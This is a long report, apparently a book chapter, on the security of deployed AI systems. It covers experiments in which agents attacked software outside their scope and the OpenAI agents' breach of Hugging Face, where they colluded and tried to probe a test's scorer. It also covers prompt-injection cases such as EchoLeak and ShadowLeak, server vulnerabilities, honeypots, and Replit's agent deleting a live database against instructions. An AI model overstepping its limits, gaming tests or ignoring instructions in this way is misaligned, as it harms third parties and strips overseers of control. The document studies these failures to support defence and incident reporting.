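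The figures have several limitations. Other language models simulated the internet and the maintainers, so nobody was harmed. The researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. They also designed the scenarios to bring it out, so 29 per cent is not an estimate for everyday use. The rate in these scenarios could have been higher, because some runs used up their steps before the attack was complete. The most serious limitation is that the model often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and may have acted differently than it would have in a real setting.

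The headline of Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) fits only part of the experiment, because the instructions in the main runs did not explicitly forbid actions outside the stated scope. In a separate test, the researchers added a line forbidding such actions to the ten scenarios that had produced the most misbehaviour. Runs with out-of-scope attacks fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49, but even that rate would be far too high for an agent that works unattended.

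On the same ten scenarios without the extra line, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs. The same automatic reply always told it to continue and use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs the model treated this as approval. Neither of the older models ever asked. A company that relies on its agent to ask first needs a person to answer, or at least an automatic reply that refuses.

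OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be correct, because a model may behave better than its predecessor on ordinary work but worse on a hard task where every permitted approach has failed. A buyer would need to know which situation is closer to the intended use.

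Anthropic's models can behave this way too. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took an incident from the institute's own testing in July and replayed it in simulation with seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Six of them frequently continued an attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. The gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded. Asking a model whether an action is acceptable is therefore a poor test of whether it will take that action. Anthropic's Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs even after the researchers added a section to its notes telling it not to attack.

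Anthropic ran its own simulated version with two newer models, which took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 but still at rates the company calls concerning. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. Souly and colleagues conclude that developers also need isolation and monitoring. An agent can't send code to an outside project from a machine without internet access, provided the isolation holds.

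## Vulnerability reports and honeypots: access to back ends and company systems

Isolating an AI system depends on ordinary software, which has its own flaws. Public evidence of these flaws comes mainly from vulnerability records and honeypots, which are decoy systems that researchers leave exposed.

### What a vulnerability record establishes

When someone finds a security flaw in a product and an authorised body confirms it, the flaw usually gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which MITRE runs. The record describes the weakness and normally gives the affected versions, the version that fixes it and a severity score from 0 to 10 on the CVSS scale. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow, but not how often anyone has tried to use it.

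A record is therefore not evidence of an attack. It also describes the product, not any particular company's installation. If the retailer ran its own model and left the server open to the internet without a password, that mistake would have no record, although it could be more dangerous than many recorded flaws.

### Common flaws in the back end

Inference software usually has functions for adding, deleting and configuring models as well as for answering prompts. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) explain in *InferD* that developers of this software often assume the operator will provide a trusted network. Ray, a program for spreading work over many machines, has a management dashboard with no login by design. Ollama, a popular program for running open models, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but its documented set-up for several users opens it to the network. If an operator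 uses that set-up on a rented cloud server without a firewall, anyone on the internet can manage the models. A survey of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services, cited by Hammouchi and Lenzini, found that many had no authentication, meaning no check on who was connecting.

Attackers can also gain access through model files, because some formats can hold program code as well as numbers and settings. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a large public library of models, in early 2024. A year later, researchers were still finding models there that exploited the same weakness.

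Such flaws can be hard to remove completely. vLLM, the open-source inference program from the delay experiments, has a setting that lets operators refuse to run code supplied with a model. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes versions that ran some of this code at start-up without checking the setting. Version 0.14.0 fixed this, but NVD's *CVE-2026-4944* describes two files in version 0.14.1 that still overrode the operator's refusal. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* describes what looks like the same defect and gives 0.18.0 as the version that fixed it. In June, NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) described another way for a malicious model to run code, which affected servers running Python in an optimised mode. Version 0.22.0 fixed it. The four records therefore probably describe three separate flaws.

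### A critical flaw in an inference server

Another vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-22778, could let a stranger run commands on the server without supplying a model. According to MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), published on 2 February, it affects versions from 0.8.3 onward and is fixed in 0.14.1. Its severity score is 9.8.

Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses in memory so that attackers don't know where it is. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message containing one of these addresses, which reduced the possible locations from about 4 billion to about eight. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that, to run commands, an attacker must also exploit a separate flaw in the software that decodes images and video. The score of 9.8 is for the two flaws combined. Red Hat, which sells products that include vLLM, gives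 the same score and found no workaround that met its standards, so operators had to update.

According to GitLab, servers with an affected version are not at risk if they don't run a video model. GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), a copy of the vLLM project's advisory, warns that a default installation has no authentication and that the attack could work even if the operator had set an access key.

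The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of a server. It listed exploitation as "none". MITRE's copy of the record, last updated in July, contains no later CISA assessment, so it does not show whether anyone has used the attack since then.

The change history in NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* shows that Red Hat added notices of a fix for AI Inference Server 3.3 on 29 June, nearly five months after vLLM's fix. A company that gets vLLM as part of another product therefore has to follow that product's updates too.

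### How often operators update

A published fix protects only those who install it. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the internet every day from February 2025 to February 2026 for Ollama servers that responded to requests from anyone. They found 152,137 addresses. The number reachable on a given day rose from 10,473 to 16,059 over that period. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and about a tenth on at least 90 days.

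The researchers then followed addresses that reported versions older than the fixes for five known flaws. By the end, between 0.43 and 2.9 per cent of these addresses had a fixed version, depending on the flaw, and 30 to 65 per cent had disappeared. For one flaw, the share of all servers with an old version fell from 55 to 24 per cent in seven months, mainly because new servers ran newer software rather than because existing ones were patched.

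Some operators may have updated their servers and moved them to new addresses. The study would count these as disappearances, so the true update rate could be higher. An old version also doesn't prove that an attack would work on a particular server. Still, a year of public fixes evidently led to few updates among servers that kept the same address. Xu and colleagues suggest working through cloud and hosting companies, which could warn their customers. Ten of these companies accounted for 47 per cent of the observations.

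### The confused deputy

An attacker may not need to break into a company's server, because the assistant already has access. When a stranger tricks the assistant into using that access, the assistant becomes a confused deputy. This problem is behind David C's warning about language models, and it can also arise in ordinary software. Suppose an office program has permission to write to the company's billing log, but the clerks who use it do not. If a clerk asks the program to save a report under the log's file name, the program overwrites the log, because it checks only its own permission.

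With an AI assistant, a stronger password would not help, because the assistant has logged in properly and is doing something it is allowed to do.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. The security company Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain confidential data by emailing the employee, who did not have to click on anything. The attack worked when the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The table, based on *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), follows the attack across four trust boundaries.

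| Boundary | Safeguard | How the attack crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| From an outside sender to the model's input | A classifier that looked for planted instructions | The email resembled ordinary business correspondence |
| From the email to the employee's other data | No firm separation | The model followed the email's instructions while it had the employee's access |
| From the model's output to the employee's screen | A filter that removed outside links | The filter missed one way of writing a link |
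| From the company to the internet | A list of approved sites | An approved Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker's server |

The confused deputy is in the second row. Microsoft could fix the two filters and the list of approved sites, but an attacker might find other wording or another approved service. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from internal documents and limiting what the assistant may retrieve based on where its instructions came from. They note that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Using these options makes Copilot less useful, because employees often want summaries of outside messages.

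Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before it was publicly announced in June. Customers had nothing to install, so the fix could reach them all at once, unlike a fix for Ollama. Microsoft reported no evidence of attacks on customers, so the only known use of this "real-world" exploit was the researchers' demonstration on a real product.

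*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS severity score of 9.3, while NVD gave it 7.5. CVSS scores are higher when damage spreads from the faulty component to systems under separate control. This may explain the gap, because it isn't obvious whether an assistant and the files it reads count as separate.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes a later case, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent could browse the web and, if the user connected it, read a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email directed it to find sensitive messages and include their contents in a request to an attacker's website. The agent sent this request from OpenAI's servers, rather than from the employee's own chat program as in EchoLeak, so a company that monitored all its own computers might have seen nothing.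 OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. As with EchoLeak, there are no known victims.

### What visitors did to decoy servers

Honeypots provide some evidence of what attackers try. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) put four imitation Ollama servers on the internet, two with a cloud company in Frankfurt and two on a university network. None ran a real model. At each site, one decoy gave fixed answers, while the other remembered a visitor's earlier requests and could do simple sums or repeat a phrase. Over 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

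| Purpose of the request | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Get information about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Use a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Elzer and colleagues did not sort visitors by motive, so their study does not show what share wanted free computing, access to data or disruption. The 19.3 per cent does not measure free computing. More than half of the requests to use a model were simple sums, probably sent to check that the server worked. Either a thief planning to use the server heavily or a researcher might run such a check.

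Some requests do suggest what the visitor wanted:

- **Free computing.** Some visitors tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Others made 501 requests to download models whose refusals someone had removed. A further 172 prompts told the model to pretend to be a more capable one, perhaps so that someone could resell access to it at a higher price, though the study gives no reason.
- **Access.** In 55 download requests, the visitor replaced the model's name with the location of a file, such as one holding passwords or cloud credentials. Other requests tried to make the server contact internal addresses.
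- **Disruption.** Elzer and colleagues list attempts to flood a model with input or make it generate text endlessly, but do not count them.
- **Undesired behaviour.** Visitors sent 27 requests containing a message that asked for Bitcoin donations, in an apparent attempt to make a model show it to other users. Only 19 prompts asked for plainly harmful content, such as a drug recipe.

The last figure suggests that jailbreaking is a minor threat to open servers of this kind. Someone who wants a drug recipe can download a model that doesn't refuse such requests and run it at home.

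The shares also depend on whether one counts requests or visitors. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, about 22 per cent of the total for all four decoys. Of the visiting addresses, 36 per cent used the main function for prompting a model, and 1.6 per cent tried to download a model.

Hammouchi and Lenzini ran a broader decoy on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It imitated 14 AI services and received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Three of those addresses sent 601 requests containing a program designed to steal passwords and access keys. These requests targeted LiteLLM, a gateway that lets a company use models from many developers. Such a gateway may hold a key for each developer, so one break-in could expose several accounts. If the retailer used one, a thief could run up large bills with every developer whose key it held.

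A version of the program that could search more kinds of cloud system appeared three days after the first, which suggests someone was still developing it. It would have returned the stolen keys inside the server's normal reply, so a company that watched only for unusual outgoing connections would have missed the theft. But the decoy never ran the program, so the study does not show that it would have worked on a real server.

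### What a decoy cannot reveal

A decoy records a request but not the reason for it. For example, Xu and colleagues asked every open Ollama server for its version and list of models, as a thief looking for a powerful machine might. Their survey ended before Elzer's decoys went online, but commercial search engines and other researchers send similar requests, so the 79.4 per cent includes an unknown amount of harmless traffic.

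Careful attackers may also recognise a decoy and leave. Hammouchi and Lenzini acknowledge that visitors will discover their server has no model if they ask it a question that needs reasoning. Their decoy can also reply within milliseconds, whereas a real model needs seconds. Elzer and colleagues added delays to hide this difference, but their decoys still could not reason. Both studies therefore probably underestimate skilled attacks.

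The decoys could not test for a confused deputy, because they had no employee's mailbox and no customer records. Elzer and colleagues saw no planted instructions in outside material and no movement into other systems, but their design left almost no opportunity for either. Hammouchi and Lenzini prepared fake credentials that would reveal any use, and nobody used them. But they had not yet put the credentials anywhere thieves would look, so they treat the result as a limitation of the set-up rather than as good news.

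The studies differed even on how often addresses returned. Hammouchi and Lenzini found that 71 per cent of addresses sent one request and never came back. In Elzer's study, an address that contacted a decoy sent it another request about two-thirds of the time. The services, dates and locations all differed, so neither figure reliably predicts how often addresses will return to another exposed server.

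### Whether a jailbreak is a security flaw

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. When the product contains a language model, the company has to decide whether a jailbreak qualifies.

One reason not to treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities is that they don't fit the usual reporting process. A vulnerability record identifies affected versions and a fix, but further training may only make a jailbreak less likely to work. The person who carries it out may also get nothing except text in their own conversation. If a retailer paid for every report of its chatbot being rude, its security team would have little time left for reports about leaked addresses.

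OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes a jailbreak from "agent escape", in which an agent uses tools or reaches systems outside its authorised limits. It treats jailbreaking mainly as a problem with the model's reasoning, and escape as a failure of the surrounding infrastructure to enforce a policy. In its example, a user persuades a coding agent over eight messages to look through files it should not see. The jailbreak succeeds, but a restriction on the agent's directory prevents the escape, so on this view the security flaw would be the absence of such a restriction.

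The case for treating jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities is strongest when the model's refusal and the filters around it are the only safeguards. If a developer relies on them to withhold instructions for making a weapon, a dependable way round them defeats a security control, just as bypassing a login page does. A universal jailbreak is also repeatable, and testers can measure how much effort it takes to find. Because the same attack may work on other companies' products, a shared record could be used to warn them. OWASP AI Exchange itself acknowledges that a jailbroken agent with very broad permissions can do harm without exceeding its authorised limits.

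Ranking reports by outcome would settle many cases. Microsoft and the NVD classify EchoLeak as information disclosure, so its severity doesn't depend on the wording of the attack. The retailer could likewise pay little for a report of a limerick and a lot for a report of another customer's leaked address, even if the same prompt produced both. But a jailbreak that is harmless today may become serious when the retailer gives the assistant a new tool, and a bounty based only on outcomes would give people little reason to report it before then.

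### Matching defences to flaws

Three general defences address most of these flaws. Least privilege means giving each program and user only the access they need. Isolation limits what a program can reach and what can reach it. Approval requires a person to confirm an action before it happens. Each defence works much better against some flaws than others.

| Flaw | Defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
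| Management interface open to the internet | Isolation on a private network | Attacks from inside that network |
| Missing authentication | A login or key for every function | Stolen keys; flaws that an attacker can use before the check |
| Code hidden in a model file | Safe-loading settings, checks on the file's source and a trial in isolation | A model with no hidden code that still misbehaves |
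| Code execution in an inference server | Quick updates; isolation from passwords and other systems | Conversations and model parameters on that server |
| Confused deputy | Least privilege, with access limited to what the least trusted source of text may see | Data that this source may see; less useful answers |
| Data leaving through links or images | Isolation, with automatic loading blocked and few approved destinations | Approved services that pass data on |
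| Harmful action by an agent | Approval by a person | Harm that needs no action; careless approval |

OWASP AI Exchange recommends enforcing an agent's permissions in the back end, independently of the model's reasoning, and checking them every time the agent calls a tool. It warns that this may be difficult to add later if the developer has controlled access only through instructions in the prompt. The retailer's £50 limit has this problem as long as it exists only in the system prompt.

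Approval works best when the action is rare and easy to check, such as a large refund. It would have done little against EchoLeak, where the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and data leaked while the answer loaded. To prevent it, the company would have had to require approval every time Copilot read a file, and employees would soon have approved everything without looking.

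## Incident reports from deployed systems

Unlike EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, many reported incidents had victims. A report's reliability depends on who wrote it. A tribunal hears both sides, and a company investigating its own outage can read its internal logs, but a customer who posts a screenshot chooses what to show.

The table classifies nine well-known incidents by outcome and by the route that led to it.

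| Incident | Outcome | Route | Who confirmed what |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Parameter leakage | Someone passed on files meant for approved researchers | Meta asked websites to remove copies |
| Mistral, 2024 | Parameter leakage | A customer's employee passed on the file | Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Service disruption | Flood of requests | OpenAI confirmed the traffic pattern, but not who caused it |
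| Cloudflare, 2025 | Service disruption | Accident | Cloudflare published the cause |
| Drift, 2025 | Unauthorised access | Stolen login tokens | Google and the supplier, Salesloft, confirmed the theft |
| Car dealer, 2023 | Undesired behaviour | Business-logic bypass, through prompt injection | A customer published screenshots |
| Air Canada, 2024 | Undesired behaviour | No attacker | A tribunal ruled on the facts |
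| Cursor, 2025 | Undesired behaviour | No attacker | A co-founder apologised |
| Replit, 2025 | Undesired behaviour | No attacker | The chief executive apologised |

Of the nine cases, only the car dealer's chatbot was compromised through one of the four attack vectors. The cases were hand-picked, so they can't establish proportions, but strikingly many of the best-documented losses required no clever message.

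### Leaked parameters and copied behaviour

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the parameters on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but people who had already downloaded the files kept them. In January 2024, a compressed model appeared on Hugging Face under an unfamiliar name, and the French developer Mistral confirmed that it was one of its old models. Mistral's chief executive said that an over-eager employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that the copy was watermarked.

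In both cases the files probably leaked through someone who had permission to hold them. Nobody had to break into a server or hide data in a chatbot's answers, so limits on outgoing traffic would not have helped.

No developer of a leading closed model appears to have confirmed a theft of its parameters since then. The nearest recent case is the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom US prosecutors charged in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. That charge concerns conversations rather than parameters. OpenAI says its widely shared code store does not hold the parameters, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters report.

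That is the company's own assurance, but people familiar with its practices told reporters that outsiders could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce a theft.

Developers have been much more willing to talk about distillation, which copies a model's behaviour but not its parameters. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so only a very low cap on each account would have made much difference. Outsiders can't check the attribution, because only Anthropic has the account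 records. A register that filed these campaigns under parameter leakage would greatly overstate parameter theft in 2026, because no parameters were taken.

### Outages by attack and by accident

ChatGPT went down repeatedly on 8 November 2023. OpenAI attributed the outages to traffic that resembled a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service with requests. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan said it was responsible, but anyone can make that claim after an outage.

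Two years later, on 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters web traffic, made ChatGPT and many other services unreachable. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an enormous attack, but the company later reported that a change to a database's permissions had doubled the size of a file used by its system for recognising automated visitors. The file then exceeded a fixed limit in the program that read it, and the program crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

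If both outages had taken down the retailer's support assistant, the retailer's staff would have seen the same unresponsive chat window each time. Even Cloudflare, with all its own data, guessed the cause wrong at first, which is another reason for a first report to record only the outcome.

### Broken business rules

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with anything a customer said. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe SUV, and the chatbot accepted. The dealership didn't hand over a car, and it removed the chatbot. The chatbot could only send messages, but if it had been connected to a sales tool without a minimum price, as the retailer's assistant is connected to a refund tool without a date check, the dealership could have lost a lot of money.

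Air Canada lost money because its chatbot gave a customer wrong information, though nobody had tricked the chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares after his grandmother died, and it replied that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The ruling does not bind other courts, but the evidence is unusually good because the tribunal could compare a screenshot of the chat with the policy.

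In April 2025, an AI support system at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also invented a policy. Customers who were having trouble staying logged in on several computers wrote to support, and the system replied that a new policy allowed only one device. One of the founders apologised, but some customers had already responded to the false reply by announcing that they were cancelling.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the agent, had told it to make no more changes. He restored the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Like the hard limit in the refund tool, this separation works whatever the model outputs.

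### The Hugging Face intrusion

Unauthorised access often starts with a person using a stolen credential. In August 2025, thieves took the tokens that connected Drift, a sales chatbot, to its customers' Salesforce databases, and Google warned that more than 700 organisations could be affected. The tokens were worth stealing because they gave the chatbot standing access to customer records. The chatbot's model played no part in the theft.

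The intruders at Hugging Face in July 2026 were AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The table follows OpenAI's technical report.

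| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages; the next day, others begin finding such notes |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call decide that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity makes the package store unavailable |
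| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents had gained administrator control of the store, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown party |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
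| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The research organisation METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to others, which often passed on parts of their work.

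*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline according to which Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between 9 and 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute over four and a half days. The count includes failed attempts, so it reflects the scale of the effort rather than the damage done.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained passwords and keys for several internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository, but the change never reached a released product. The only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild servers and replace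 credentials, and it has published no estimate of the cost.

During the clean-up, the investigators tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the logs because they looked like an attack. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly published weights, and ran it on their own servers. A mistaken refusal like this amounts to a loss of service for a security team during an emergency.

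The accounts differ on why the agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face's investigators, who worked from logs of actions, inferred that the aim was to steal the test's solutions. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they assumed in their reasoning that the scoring program would check how they had obtained an answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If so, the agents could have cheated on the test without attacking anyone.

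METR's evidence on motive is better, though it has limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact confidential material. The team spent six days at the company and used AI agents to read most of the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They admit they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

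### One event, several victims

OpenAI and Hugging Face would classify the same intrusion under different outcomes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks, which makes the intrusion undesired behaviour for OpenAI. Hugging Face neither owned the agents nor gave them instructions, so for it the intrusion was unauthorised access, whether the intruder was a person or a program. On 16 July, Hugging Face could already identify that outcome without knowing which model was involved.

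Other parties suffered too, and OpenAI itself suffered more than one outcome.

| Affected party | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Undesired behaviour | Agents attacked outside systems instead of doing their tasks |
| OpenAI | Unauthorised access | Agents gained administrator control of parts of its research systems |
| OpenAI | Service disruption | The package store went down on 4 July |
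| Hugging Face | Unauthorised access | Agents reached internal data, credentials and code |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | Unauthorised access | Agents took over the customer's program and worked from there |
| A user of an unnamed storage service | Unauthorised access | Agents kept files in the user's account |

Counting rows gives six incidents here, while counting events gives one, or two if the July outage is treated separately. Either method is acceptable, but figures from databases that use different methods cannot be added together. The simplest solution is to give each event a number and list the affected parties under it, each with its own outcome.

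A single label can also make an event hard to find. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward. It describes harm to Hugging Face's property, and its summary doesn't mention OpenAI, so someone searching the monitor for failures at OpenAI could easily miss it.

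The label can also affect how a company responds to an incident. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue the goals their developer intended) as a failure of security. In early July, its security staff found and closed the break-in at the package store, but incident leaders did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages to one another. If staff had also recorded the event as undesired behaviour, someone might have asked why the agents were behaving this way before restarting the tests.

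### More cases, and a lawsuit

Agents other than OpenAI's have also gone outside their tests. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The UK institute had an incident in its own testing that month and later replayed it in simulation. When an institute runs an agent built on someone else's model, "the owner" can mean either organisation, so a useful report has to name both.

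California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

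IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but told investigators of more than 80. These incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. The complaint presents only the state's side and no court has tested it, but it is a valuable source because the investigators could ask for information that OpenAI had not published.

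The alleged incidents involve the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, among others. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* also lists foreign government databases with sensitive health information. If agents did read patients' records, the harm could be worse than anything at Hugging Face, because a medical history can't be replaced like a stolen password.

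Another incident allegedly occurred on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent left its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. An incident report should therefore give separate times for detection and containment.

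### What a report should contain

Most of these accounts follow no common format, so comparing them takes a lot of guesswork. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues propose a standard form in *Position* (a different paper from the one on faults in safety testing). They asked twelve industry experts what they would want to know about an AI security incident, then compared the answers with existing databases and the documentation developers publish about their models. The form has more than 25 questions in four main parts, plus space for comments and links to related incidents. The right-hand column below shows part of the form filled in for the retailer's toaster refund.

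| Part | What the form asks | The toaster refund |
|---|---|---|
| Basic details | Incident number, date, reporter and organisation, anonymously if necessary | The retailer's security team |
| The AI system | Model and version, intended and actual use, suppliers of data, weights and code, and details such as the system prompt | A rented language model for customer support, with its refund instructions |
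| The incident | Whether it really happened or came from a test; cause, intent, attack type, target, access and existing safeguards | Real; no date check; a customer lied to get money through the refund tool |
| The consequences | Rules broken, harm, effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and whether other systems are at risk | Cost of one toaster; loss of integrity; any shop with a similar refund tool is at risk |

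The questions about existing safeguards and other systems at risk are probably the most useful to outsiders, because another organisation could act on the answers the same day. Some other details are harder to share. Bieringer and colleagues would like reports to specify the model precisely, if possible including its weights, so that others can reproduce the incident. But a report that included the weights would itself leak the model's parameters. They acknowledge the conflict with trade secrets and suggest leaving the weights out or giving the details to a trusted third party.

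The form is much better suited to reporting a dishonest customer than the intruders at Hugging Face. It leaves out the use of AI to carry out attacks, and it has no good way to describe agents or systems with several models. It also includes a question about the attacker's malicious intent, partly to confirm that the event was a security incident. The OpenAI case falls outside the form because OpenAI intended no attack and nobody outside the company was directing the agents. The Air Canada and Cursor cases fall outside it for a similar reason.

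The form's definition of an incident includes events that only potentially affect a system, so a weakness found in a test can count as an incident. Bieringer and colleagues say it may be better to narrow the definition later. For now, anyone who counts completed forms should separate tests from real losses.

METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and outside researchers to lead or review the investigation of serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data. A questionnaire can record that agents attacked a company, but finding out which part of their training made this likely requires experiments.

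### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office and national authorities. A voluntary code of practice, finalised in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Under the code, they have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its parameters, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

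Since January 2026, California law has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers stolen parameters and loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, so a thief could copy a leading model and the developer might have nothing to report. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, and the state brought its case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

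The retailer only rents its advanced model, so it has no duties as a developer under either law. But ordinary data-protection law applies if its assistant shows one shopper another's home address. In the UK and the EU, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The same deadline applies whether a jailbreak or a carelessly set permission caused the breach.

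The invented returns policy, the false refund and the outage would usually trigger none of these duties. Compulsory reports will therefore cover leaked personal data more fully than misbehaviour, and this difference will reflect what the law requires to be reported as much as how the systems behave.

### Why collections of incidents mislead

Companies have good reasons not to publish incidents, since a report can bring lawsuits, frighten customers and give other attackers ideas. Nobody usually knows how many incidents go unpublished, but the lawsuit allows a rough estimate for OpenAI. If California's figures are right, the company had published at most a third of the incidents it described to investigators.

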